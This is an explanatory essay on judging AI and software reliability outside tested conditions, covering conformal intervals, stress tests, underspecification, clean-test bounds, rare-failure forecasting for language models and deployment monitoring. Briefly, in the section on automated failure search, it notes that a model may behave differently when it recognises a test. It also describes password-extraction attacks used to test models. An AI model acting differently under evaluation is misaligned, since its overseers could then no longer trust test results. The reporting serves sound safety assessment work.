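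Conformal methods sometimes work well outside the conditions their guarantee covers. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used them to decide which sentences a clinician should check when an AI model summarises medical documents. One part of the system flags important source sentences that the summary seems to have left out. Its target was to miss, on average, no more than 15 percent of a document's true omissions.

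The researchers set the flagging thresholds on one of five document collections, which ranged from chest X-ray reports to scientific articles, and applied them unchanged to each of the other four. Of the 20 possible transfers, 19 met the target, and in the other one 15.5 percent of omissions went unflagged.

The thresholds missed only about 2 to 10 percent of omissions on the collections for which the researchers had set them, so the miss rate could rise noticeably before exceeding 15 percent. For this margin, clinicians would have had to check 62 to 72 percent of the source sentences in the three collections with the longest documents.

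The margin was smaller for a second target, which allowed at most 15 percent of summaries to contain an unsupported statement that the system had failed to flag. In a collection of hospital discharge summaries, the rate was 12.7 percent when the researchers calibrated on a random sample. It rose to 17.5 percent when they calibrated on short documents and tested on long ones, which have more opportunities for error.

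These results also depend on who decides what counts as an omission. The researchers used labels from GPT-5, an AI model. On 15 doctor–patient conversations, the system missed 3.3 percent of omissions according to those labels, but 6.7 and 21 percent according to two clinicians. The figures are rough because there were so few conversations, but disagreement about what counts as an omission may have affected the results more than the change of document type.

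Bedi and colleagues recommend recalibrating for each new setting, since the guarantee doesn't apply after a shift. A margin helps if the shift makes errors somewhat larger, but you can't tell from the old data how large the margin needs to be. In the yacht tests, the typical prediction error grew 70-fold under the hard shift, too much for any margin an engineer would ordinarily allow.

### Bounds that state their assumption

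An alternative is to state the continuation assumption and calculate what follows from it, as in the earlier example of a curve with a limited slope. Pfister and Bühlmann take the limits from the slopes within the observed range. If f(10) = 12 at the edge of the data and those slopes run from 0.5 to 2, then f(14) lies between 14 and 20. Someone who needs a single prediction can take the midpoint, 17, which minimises the worst-case error.

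With several inputs, each data point gives its own lower and upper limit for the new case. The true value must lie within all of these limits, so the analyst keeps the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. Pfister and Bühlmann divide the gap between these two by the typical size of the noise, and advise caution when the result exceeds 1. This score can be zero even far from the data, if the outcome doesn't depend on the input that has changed.

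The same approach works for changes in the slope. Suppose the slope at *x* = 10 is 1, and throughout the data it has changed by between −0.1 and 0.2 per unit of *x*. If that continues, f(14) lies between 15.2 and 17.6, a narrower range than before. At *x* = 30, though, the range is 12 to 72, wider than the 22 to 52 from the first assumption. The observations are consistent with both assumptions, so the analyst needs some other reason to choose between them.

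The researchers turn these bounds into prediction intervals by applying them to percentiles. An 80 percent interval runs from the lower bound on the 10th percentile to the upper bound on the 90th. They tested this on two data sets, predicting the mass of a tree's leaves from the area of its crown and the age of abalone from measurements such as shell length. They divided each set into eight size ranges and predicted each range from the other seven. Standard intervals, including conformal ones, covered too few cases in some ranges. The new intervals avoided this, though they were sometimes wider than necessary.

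This is encouraging, but only the smallest and largest size ranges test extrapolation beyond the ends of the data. The other six have data on both sides. Pfister and Bühlmann acknowledge that any mathematical guarantee for extrapolation "must rely on uncheckable conditions".

People who know the subject can judge this assumption, which is its advantage over a kernel. Concrete, for example, gains strength more and more slowly as it ages. Its slope after 28 days is therefore likely to be lower than any slope observed before then, and a lower bound based on the earlier slopes would be too high. An engineer could see this without any data on older concrete, and could set the lower bound to zero with good reason to think the concrete won't weaken.

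### When several models agree

Analysts often fit several models and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. A common version, the deep ensemble, trains several neural networks of the same design from different random starting points. In the Lawal and colleagues benchmark, an ensemble of five networks gave wider intervals where its errors were larger, even under the hard shift, with a median correlation of 0.65 between width and error. But the intervals covered only 60 percent of cases, so they understated the risk. They were still useful for ranking predictions by risk, and an engineer with time to check only a few could reasonably start with those that have the widest intervals.

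Rescaling the intervals might restore coverage, but finding the right scale requires outcomes from the new conditions. The benchmark didn't test whether a scale learned from old data would work. Some methods adjust their intervals as outcomes arrive, but only after the model is in use.

An identity shows what disagreement can and can't reveal. If *K* models make the predictions f₁ to f_K, with average f̄, and the true value is *y*, then

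(1/K) Σ(fₖ − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + (1/K) Σ(fₖ − f̄)².

The left side is the models' average squared error. The last term is their disagreement, which anyone can calculate in advance. The term before it is the error they share, and calculating it requires the true value. If five models predict 19, 19.5, 20, 20.5 and 21, and the true value is 10, the average squared error is 100.5, of which disagreement accounts for 0.5.

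If models disagree widely, at least some of them must be badly wrong, but models that agree may still share an error. This can easily happen when they are trained on the same data, especially if they also have the same design. In the cyclone experiment, all five copies of the weather model trained without strong storms failed on such storms, and comparing the copies with each other would not have revealed the gap in their training.

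Using different kinds of model makes a shared error less likely but doesn't rule it out. For the buildings with 40 percent glazing, the tree-based methods predicted 22.8, the ensemble 24.5 and a Gaussian process 21.9. The spread correctly suggested that the data didn't settle the answer. But it would have been a mistake to treat it as the range of possible answers, because the observed average was 25.4, higher than all three predictions.

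### Abstaining and stating the condition

When the data contain nothing comparable to a new case, a method that withholds a prediction is more useful than one that gives a narrow interval that misses the true value. Because the decision still has to be made, Lawal and colleagues suggest falling back on a cautious default, a safety margin, human review or a new measurement, and reporting how often this happens.

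A system that abstains too broadly discards good predictions. Bedi and colleagues compared their system, which flags individual sentences, with one that withholds an entire summary if it may contain an unsupported statement. To meet the same 15 percent target, the second system withheld between 28 and 84 percent of summaries, many of which contained no unsupported statement, while theirs flagged only 8 to 24 percent of sentences.

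Huang proposes models that abstain when they predict that their stated confidence is unreliable, and a system in which a small model passes difficult cases to a larger one. These methods are useful under conditions that the training data covers. Outside those conditions, the prediction of which cases are difficult may also be wrong, and a larger model trained on the same range of conditions may be no more accurate.

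Anyone who still has to give a number should state the assumption it depends on. A 95 percent interval around a straight line will contain the true value 95 percent of the time only if the line continues. If there is a one in five chance that it levels off instead, and the interval always misses when it does, the real coverage is 0.8 × 95 = 76 percent. That figure depends on the one in five chance, which the old data don't provide.

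For the curve that reached 12 at *x* = 10, an analyst could report that f(14) will be between 14 and 20 if the slope stays within its past limits, and 12 if the curve levels off. A user who needs the value to stay below 25 can accept either answer without deciding between them. But if the value has to be at least 13, the user should investigate whether the curve levels off before relying on the prediction.

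## What do stress tests and long runs of clean tests show?

Anyone who doubts an extrapolation can collect new outcomes. One way is a stress test, which runs a system under conditions chosen to be difficult or unusual. Another is to run the system many times under ordinary conditions and count the failures.

A claim of robustness covers every condition in some range, so a single failure within that range refutes it, while a pass shows only that the system worked under the conditions tried. Suppose a manufacturer claims that a pump works at any temperature down to −30 °C. If it seizes at −20 °C, the claim is false, however well the pump ran at other temperatures. A successful run at −20 °C doesn't rule out a seizure at −25 °C. The asymmetry is weaker for claims that allow some failures. If the manufacturer claims only that 999 of 1,000 starts succeed, one failed start could happen by chance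 even if the claim is true.

Passing a stress test can be evidence about untried conditions if engineers know that those conditions are easier. A beam that holds 15 tonnes will also hold 10. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this reasoning seldom works for software because it requires an identifiable source of stress and a system that responds to it smoothly, and software normally lacks both. Programs fail on particular combinations of events. A payroll program that handles a million employees can still crash on one who was born on 29 February. Littlewood and Strigini therefore regard stress testing of software mainly as a way to find bugs, and much less as a way to measure reliability.

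### How testers choose the conditions

Many stress tests use the worst conditions on record. For example, engineers may check a flood barrier against the highest tide of the past century. That test leaves out higher tides and combinations that haven't occurred yet, such as a fairly high tide during a power cut. The AI weather model trained without strong cyclones did well on weaker ones, so a test based on the worst storms in its data would have missed the fault.

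Testers can also aim at suspected weak points. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes three common designs. Testers compare subgroups of cases, such as patients with different skin types. They change all the inputs in the same way, for instance by using a different camera. They also alter a single detail that shouldn't affect the answer. In each design, testers have to think of the subgroup, change or detail beforehand, and they may overlook the one that matters, as happened with large debris and the shuttle's tiles.

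AI developers also search for failures automatically, with programs that adjust the input until the model misbehaves. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that such a search may find failures so rare that they would never come up in use. It may also miss real ones, because it varies the wrong features of the input or settles on one that is only better than similar inputs. An unsuccessful search therefore shows only that one method, with one budget, found nothing. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

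Testers choose stress tests for their difficulty, so the share that a system fails does not estimate its failure rate in use.

### Equal scores, different failures

Before 2020, researchers often blamed a model's failures in deployment on a conflict between its training data and its task. For example, one model for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Any model that scored as well as possible on the training images would use the ink, so every retrained copy should fail in the same way when the ink is missing.

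D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices made in training. On ordinary held-out images, the copies performed almost identically, with an average accuracy of 75.9 percent and a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On coarsely pixelated versions of the same images, the average was 19.7 percent and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images gave little indication of its accuracy on distorted ones, and the same was true between one kind of distortion and another.

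They found the same thing in a model that detects diabetic eye disease. Ten copies of it differed more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Only 287 images came from the new camera, but chance would not easily explain the increase.

D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification: the training data and the held-out test leave open which of many equally good models the training will produce. Their simplest example is an epidemic. At first almost everyone is susceptible, so in the standard model infections grow at the rate

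β − 1/D,

where β is the rate of transmission per day and *D* is the number of days for which a person stays infectious. The early case counts reveal only this difference. If infections grow at a rate of 0.1 per day, then β = 1.1 with *D* = 1 fits the counts, and so does β = 0.15 with *D* = 20. But at the peak of the epidemic, 0.4 percent of the population is infected if *D* is 1, and 30 percent if *D* is 20. The formula is exactly right in both cases. Which forecast the analyst gets depends on the values from which the fitting program happens to start. Doctors could settle the matter by finding out how long patients stay infectious.

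Underspecification explains the differences between copies better than it explains their poor results. Pixelation lowered the average image classifier's accuracy by 56 points, while the copies mostly differed by only a few points. Even the best of the 50 probably scored below 30 percent, so most of the failure was common to all 50.

The 2026 engineering benchmark by Lawal and colleagues confirms that gains on old data poorly predict gains under conditions those data don't include. The 2025 cyclone experiment qualifies the finding, because all five copies of the weather model shared the same fault.

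A larger test set of the same kind doesn't help, because it can't distinguish between two worlds that produce the same data. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that randomly splitting one data set can also put a misleading clue, like the ink, into both the training and the test data. A stress test can help because it adds a different kind of observation.

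### What 3,000 clean tests allow

Now suppose that the conditions of use don't change, and that a system passes *n* independent tests under those conditions. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent. For small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly

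p = 3/n.

After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.1 percent, which still allows about 1,000 failures in a million uses. The system may be much better, or even perfect, but to lower the bound to one failure in a million uses, the tester needs about 3 million clean tests. A single failure in *n* tests raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

The 95 percent confidence figure is easy to misread because, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, "confidence" has two meanings. In classical statistics, it measures how hard the test would be for an unreliable system to pass. In Bayesian statistics, it is the probability that the system is reliable, given the test result and what the assessor believed beforehand. Suppose that 99 of every 100 systems fail on 1 percent of uses and the other never fails. An unreliable system passes 300 tests in a row about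 5 percent of the time, so roughly five unreliable systems pass for every reliable one. A system that passes therefore meets the classical standard for a failure rate below 1 percent, but it probably fails on 1 percent of uses.

The rule also depends on the mix of conditions. If only 30 of the 3,000 clean tests took place in the cold, the bound on the failure rate in cold weather is about 10 percent, so a million uses in the cold could produce up to about 100,000 failures. If no tests took place in the cold, they set no bound for those conditions.

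*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when tests may be correlated, a growing number of clean ones can eventually reduce an assessor's confidence in the system. Suppose a good system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing each test, independently of the others. A bad system has a 1 percent chance of failing the first test, and every later test repeats the first result. The bad system then has a 99 percent chance of passing a million tests, while the good one has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance. A million clean tests would therefore be evidence that the system is the bad one. This can't happen if the system may be free of faults, because a faultless system passes every test.

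### The arguments of 1993

Some systems must fail so rarely that testing can't come close to showing that they meet the requirement. The usual example is the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours for critical equipment in civil aircraft. Even at that rate, according to Littlewood and Strigini, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure over 30 years.

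They asked what an assessor with no prior opinion should conclude from *t₀* hours without failure. On their assumptions, the probability of surviving another *t* hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 clean hours, the system therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only a 1 percent chance of lasting another 99,000. For an even chance of a billion clean hours, the assessor must first observe a billion, or about 114,000 years. Strong prior beliefs could shorten the test, but the conclusion would then rest mostly on those beliefs. An assessor who tests for 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million must practically have believed before the test that the system would last that long.

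*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli from the same year, reached the same conclusion from the expected length of a test. A system with a one in a billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight would run for about 1.1 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

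They also ruled out two apparent shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of a program's failure rate after each of six fixes. Even if that line continued to the required rate, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, two versions will fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. But suppose joint failures occur once in 10 million hours because the teams find the same parts of the problem difficult. A test lasting 100 years would then have about a 92 percent chance of showing no joint failure, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the versions are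 independent. In an experiment with 27 versions of one program, joint failures were far more common than independence would imply. Butler and Finelli point out that such experiments can show that the independence assumption fails for fairly unreliable programs, but can't show that it holds for extremely reliable ones.

Other evidence, such as a company's track record, adds less than one might hope. If a company's methods have produced ten systems and all ten were reliable enough, an assessor with no prior opinion should still give the next one about a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. Littlewood and Strigini accept that a good track record and a long clean run together are better evidence than either alone, but they don't expect the combination to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

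### Replies and ways around the limit

These arguments don't set one limit for all software. Butler and Finelli's own figures show how much depends on how often a system receives an input. The table gives the expected time to the first failure in a test, if the system just meets the requirement for a ten-hour flight and each test takes a tenth of a second:

| Inputs in use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
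| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

A flight-control program belongs in the top row. A program that acts rarely is much easier to test. However, slower systems usually take longer to process each input, so the lower rows tend to understate the testing time.

Looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that readers had credited them with fixed limits on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They replied that the limit depends on the system and the evidence, and that cheaper computers had made far longer simulated tests possible. But other doubts then become more important, such as whether the simulator works correctly and whether the program that marks the answers recognises a wrong one.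 If the marking program overlooks the one kind of mistake that occurs, even a billion clean results are weak evidence.

They also reported that some engineers reacted by wanting to give up on probabilities for design faults altogether. Others cited the 1993 argument to defend the existing rules for aircraft software, which prescribe good practice without requiring a figure for reliability. Littlewood and Strigini were right to reject both reactions, because whether one set of practices leaves fewer dangerous systems in service than another is a question about frequencies, even if nobody can yet answer it precisely.

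Another reply is to look for evidence that a system has no faults at all. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a safety system with two channels, either of which can shut down the plant. Channel A is complex, and testing supports only a modest claim about it. Channel B is so simple that analysis might show it to be perfect. As Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues summarise the result in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, the probability that both fail is at most

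(probability that A fails) × (probability that B is imperfect).

If A fails once in 10,000 demands and there is a 1 in 100 chance that B has a fault, the system fails at most once in a million demands. By the 3/*n* rule, confirming A's failure rate takes about 30,000 clean demands, which is feasible, while testing the whole system directly would take 3 million. But the 1 in 100 figure also needs evidence. A mathematical proof can support it, but Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof concerns a description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

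Assessors of autonomous vehicles face a similar problem. *CUBICS* (2026) says that showing by mileage alone that these vehicles avoid rare catastrophes is impractical, and it estimates a separate failure probability for each kind of situation. Other researchers use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a few prior beliefs and the method takes the worst case consistent with them. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive worst-case probabilities that software will run without failure in future. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes an application called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company deploys its vehicles in stages and safe operation at one stage strengthens the case for the next.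 Staged deployment limits the harm while evidence is limited, but it spreads the risk over time without removing it.

Such methods can also carry evidence from one set of conditions to another. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), an assessor starts with 80 percent confidence in a vehicle's software and 90 percent confidence that it does no worse in a new context than in the old one. After 200 clean runs in the new context, the assessor's confidence in the software is 84.4 percent. Another 1,000 clean runs from the old context raise it to about 89.9 percent, where it levels off. That limit depends on the assessor's starting beliefs, so more runs from the old context cannot make up for doubt about whether the two contexts are comparable.

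Designers can also avoid needing such reliability. Under British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s, they could never claim that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so the plant needed separate safeguards to provide any further reliability.

### Forecasting the worst case from near misses

A count of clean tests doesn't show how close each pass came to failure. Jones and colleagues use this information to forecast rare failures of language models. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that has never produced a harmful answer may still have a small probability of producing one. The researchers measure this probability, *p*, for each query in a small test set and use the results to forecast the highest *p* in a much larger set.

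They first convert *p* into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with *p*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the highest values in a large sample follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which

log(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

when ψ is high. They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the worst of *n* queries, they extend the line to the score that only one query in *n* exceeds.

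Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability *p* of about 1 in 9 million of causing a failure, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of about 1 in 3,000. The value of −log *p* has halved, from 16 to 8. If it halves again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, it will be 4 for the worst of 10,000 and 2 for the worst of 100,000, which means probabilities of about 2 and 14 percent. A developer who had tried each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no failure.

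The researchers tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the highest probability 72 percent of the time. It was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Small risks can also add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 percent.

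These results are useful, but the method still extrapolates, because it assumes that the line continues instead of assuming that a clean record will stay clean. The researchers tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion takes six. They expect the line to extend that far, but they have no outcomes at that scale to check it against. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, and they acknowledge that real users may adapt their queries to the model.

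### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the forecast can be badly wrong on real messages. They took messages marked as toxic from a collection of chatbot conversations and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all 11 models they tested.

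Their analysis attributes some of the error to chance, since another test set would have given slightly different top scores, and some to the true relationship bending where the forecast assumes a straight line. The most dangerous part arises when the small test set lacks a rare kind of input that later appears in use. If scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, no method can forecast the rare-input scores from the common inputs alone.

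Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small part and a large part, forecast the worst scores in the large part from the small one, and adjusted the model to reduce the error. But a model can also become more predictable by getting worse. In one trial without a safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method blocks adjustments aimed at raising a risk score.

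In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret. A test set of 44 attempts to extract it usually contained none of the rare, most effective kind, while a later set of 891 usually contained at least one. The special training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. In another experiment, where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding traps, it reduced the error by a factor of 14. Ordinary training for better performance reduced that error by a factor of 15, so the special training had a clear advantage only after a further correction to the forecasts. On the toxic messages, a gentler version of the special training that barely changed the model reduced the error by a factor of 3.2.

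The researchers also tested a shift by drawing the small set only from the mildest kind of password attack and the large set from the other kinds. The untrained model's squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Training with the same mismatch reduced the error by a factor of 58.7, almost as much as without a shift. This training needed samples of the later inputs. It can prepare a model for a shift that the developer can already sample, but the experiments don't show that it would help with an unforeseen one.

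Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two sets of conditions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the number of uses is large enough. Suppose new users behave exactly like the old ones except in one query in a million. Comparing ordinary samples would almost never reveal the difference, but about 1,000 such queries would occur in a billion uses, and they could include all the worst failures.

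### Can a test set represent open-ended use?

The 3/*n* rule and the forecasts from near misses both require test cases that resemble real ones and occur in the same proportions. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that a program's reliability always depends on the environment in which it is used, and that the same operating system is far more reliable at some sites than at others. They added that engineers could sometimes describe the environment well enough to sample from it, and that later use had confirmed some of their predictions.

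A representative sample of chatbot conversations is much harder to define. Mukundan and colleagues argue that a tester can assign a probability to every possible input, but future users' inputs won't necessarily follow those probabilities. What people type depends on their own choices, the model's earlier replies, the interface and the work they are doing. Even a random sample of last month's conversations may not represent next month's, because a new version of the model gives different replies and people respond to them differently. Mukundan and colleagues conclude that an average benchmark score can't serve as a guarantee when nobody can justify the link between the test and future use.

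In one study, 1,298 people considered ten medical scenarios. The language models did well when researchers tested them alone, but people who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people who relied on their usual resources. Some users left out important information or didn't follow good advice, and some models misinterpreted what users had written. A test set of complete, well-written case descriptions would not have revealed these problems.

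This argument doesn't rule out representative tests for narrower tasks. If a hospital uses a model only to copy dates from its own discharge letters, it can test the model on a random sample of those letters, and the result will apply as long as the letters and the model stay the same. For more open-ended uses, Mukundan and colleagues recommend testing particular scenarios and making correspondingly narrow claims. The claims should specify the tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions that the evidence covers.

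In another study they cite, physicians assessed 888 answers from four chatbots to 222 medical questions and judged between 5 and 13 percent of each chatbot's answers unsafe. This is enough to refute a claim that these chatbots never give patients harmful advice, but it doesn't show how often they do so in routine use.

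## What can monitoring do once the model is in use?

Monitoring collects evidence from the new conditions, which no advance test can do. But that evidence arrives only after people have started to rely on the model. It therefore can't validate an extrapolation in advance, though monitoring can limit how long people rely on a false one.

That length of time depends on what people do with the evidence. During the 2009 pandemic, Google could see Flu Trends' errors in official figures within weeks, but it didn't rebuild the model until September. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of current practice, treats detection, notification, analysis and response as separate stages, of which only the last changes what the system does.

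### Watching the inputs

Inputs are available before outcomes, so many monitors compare recent inputs with the training data and raise an alarm when the difference passes a threshold. As in the fever clinic, such a monitor can't detect a change in the rule linking inputs to outcomes if the inputs themselves stay the same.

Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested label-free monitoring on 1.37 million loans from an 11-year period. Four monitors tracked the applicants' data, the model's scores and its confidence. Their readings changed when the applicants' data changed. When only the outcomes changed, every reading stayed exactly the same in every period because none of the monitors used outcomes.

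Input monitors also react to harmless changes. On the loan data, ordinary change over the years eventually pushed the combined alarm score to its maximum, even though no fault had been added. Solozobov cites a team that tested its supply-chain models for drift and found that every test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice.

Both problems appear in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026). Its monitors checked 22 input variables at each step, so some crossed the alarm threshold by chance before anything had changed. Later the classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were right, fell from 78 to below 70 percent, but no monitor gave a reliable signal.

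*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) presents a method meant to ignore harmless changes by using estimates of the model's errors in place of the true ones. This helps when the inputs move towards cases that were already difficult, but not when only the rule linking inputs to outcomes changes.

### Waiting for outcomes

A monitor that compares predictions with outcomes can detect a change in the rule, but only after the outcomes are known. According to Solozobov, that takes 30 to 180 days in fraud detection and 12 to 36 months in consumer credit. In the drift simulation, an alarm based on precision went off soon after the decline began if outcomes were immediate, and several steps later if they took a week. With delays of months or years, which are realistic in mental health care, it never went off during the simulated period.

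Suppose that people use a model 5,000 times a day and each outcome takes 30 days to appear. If the model starts to fail on the first day, people will use it 5,000 × 30 = 150,000 times before anyone sees the first outcome. If the fault adds one wrong answer per 100 uses, that makes 1,500 extra wrong answers. The number of uses before someone stops the model is

uses per day × (days until outcomes appear + days to gather enough of them + days to respond).

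If gathering takes six days and responding takes two, the total is 190,000. A better statistical test shortens only the six days.

Some outcomes never become known. A bank that turns down an applicant doesn't find out whether that person would have repaid, so it can't tell from its records that the model has begun to reject good customers. When outcomes are only delayed, early signs can sometimes reveal a problem sooner. The payment company Stripe, for example, uses disputed payments as an early sign that a fraud model is getting worse. Relying on an early sign assumes that its link with the final outcome hasn't changed.

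### Alarms that can run for years

Checking the outcomes every day also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a standard test has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, that rate applies to a single check. If nothing has changed and 30 daily checks use separate data, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 percent.

Testing the same data set repeatedly as it grows also raises the rate of false alarms, as Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) showed with simulations in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They recommend sequential tests, which keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit, however long the tests run.

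One way to build such a test is to treat it as a series of bets, an approach that *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) applies to error rates and other risks. Suppose that an error rate of up to 10 percent is acceptable. The analyst starts with an imaginary capital of 1, doubles it after each error and multiplies it by 8/9 after each correct answer. At an error rate of exactly 10 percent, the average multiplier is

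0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1,

so the capital doesn't grow on average. At lower error rates it tends to shrink. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the capital *ever* reaches a value *c* to 1/*c*. If the alarm goes off at 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 percent.

If the error rate jumps to 20 percent at the start, the capital typically reaches 20 after about 70 outcomes. A rise to 12 percent takes about 1,400 outcomes to detect, even with the best fixed bet for that rate. If staff check 5 percent of 5,000 daily uses, they get 250 outcomes a day, so gathering 1,400 takes nearly six days on top of the 30-day wait.

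The guarantee limits false alarms but not the time a real change can go unnoticed. A long run of good results can lengthen this delay. After 1,000 outcomes with 5 percent errors, the capital is practically zero, and it would take about 1,800 more outcomes at an error rate of 20 percent to bring it up to 20.

Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a standard remedy, which is to start a new test at every outcome and raise the alarm when any test reaches its threshold. False alarms will then eventually happen, but the average wait for one is at least *c* outcomes. With *c* = 500,000 and 5,000 outcomes a day, the average wait is at least 100 days, and detecting a jump to 20 percent errors still takes only about 300 outcomes.

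Their test also ignores harmless shifts, because it raises an alarm only when the error rate has clearly risen by more than a chosen tolerance. They tried it on a network that reads handwritten digits, using images that were blurred, had a zigzag drawn across them, or had the digit moved or slanted. Only moving or slanting the digit consistently did serious harm, although that is arguably the mildest change to a person, so someone judging by eye would probably have worried about the wrong shift.

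To help find the cause of an alarm, *WATCH* runs a second test on the inputs alone. In its example of a model that predicts sepsis from a patient's age, both tests should react if patients become much older than those in the training data. If a new microbe makes children unusually ill, only the test that uses outcomes should react, which points to a change in the rule linking age to sepsis.

Tests of this kind reduce each case to a score, so they miss any change that leaves the distribution of scores the same. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Conformal Blindness*, constructed a very large shift in simulated data that such a test couldn't detect. A later paper by the same author, *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, did the same by replacing images of digits with images of letters selected to match their scores. Missing such a change does little harm if the score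 measures everything users care about. But a monitor that records only the size of a flood model's errors will show no change if the model goes from predicting water levels 10 cm too high to predicting them 10 cm too low.

### Intervals that adjust after each error

An alarm leaves the model's predictions as they were. Adaptive conformal inference instead adjusts the next prediction interval after every outcome. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, start with ordinary conformal intervals, which take their width from past errors, and update the miss rate they aim for:

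αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the long-run target miss rate, αₜ is the rate used for the current interval, and errₜ is 1 if that interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how fast the rate adjusts. With a target of 10 percent and the researchers' step size of 0.005, a miss lowers the rate from 10 to 9.55 percent, which widens the next interval. A hit raises it only to 10.05 percent, which narrows the next interval slightly, so it takes nine hits to offset one miss.

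With these settings, after *T* predictions the share of misses differs from 10 percent by at most

(0.9 + 0.005) / (0.005 × T) = 181/T.

That is 18 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 1.8 after 10,000. The proof relies on the fact that αₜ equals its starting value minus γ times the number of excess misses. If αₜ falls below zero, the method gives an infinitely wide interval, which can't miss, so αₜ can't fall any further. For a similar reason, it can't rise far above 1. Since αₜ stays within limits, so does the number of excess misses.

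This guarantee needs no continuation assumption and holds even through a pandemic or a market crash. But it concerns the average over the whole run, so it doesn't establish how far to trust the next interval. Nine infinite intervals followed by an empty one also have 90 percent coverage, and they are useless. If a sudden change makes every interval miss, αₜ takes 23 misses in a row to fall from 10 percent to below zero.

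Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks, and it performed well on all of them. Intervals without the adjustment failed clearly on four, including the US mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. But Gibbs and Candès averaged coverage over 500 trading days at a time, so a very bad week would barely have changed the average.

Late outcomes weaken the guarantee. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that a 30-step delay splits the rule into 30 separate sequences, each updated using every thirtieth outcome. Adding up their limits gives 30 × 181/*T*. With one prediction a day, guaranteeing an average within 10 percentage points of the target would take about 149 years, compared with five years without the extra delay. These are worst-case figures. In simulations, the effect of a delay often depended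 on its length relative to how long conditions persisted. A ten-day delay matters less if conditions last for months than if they change every week.

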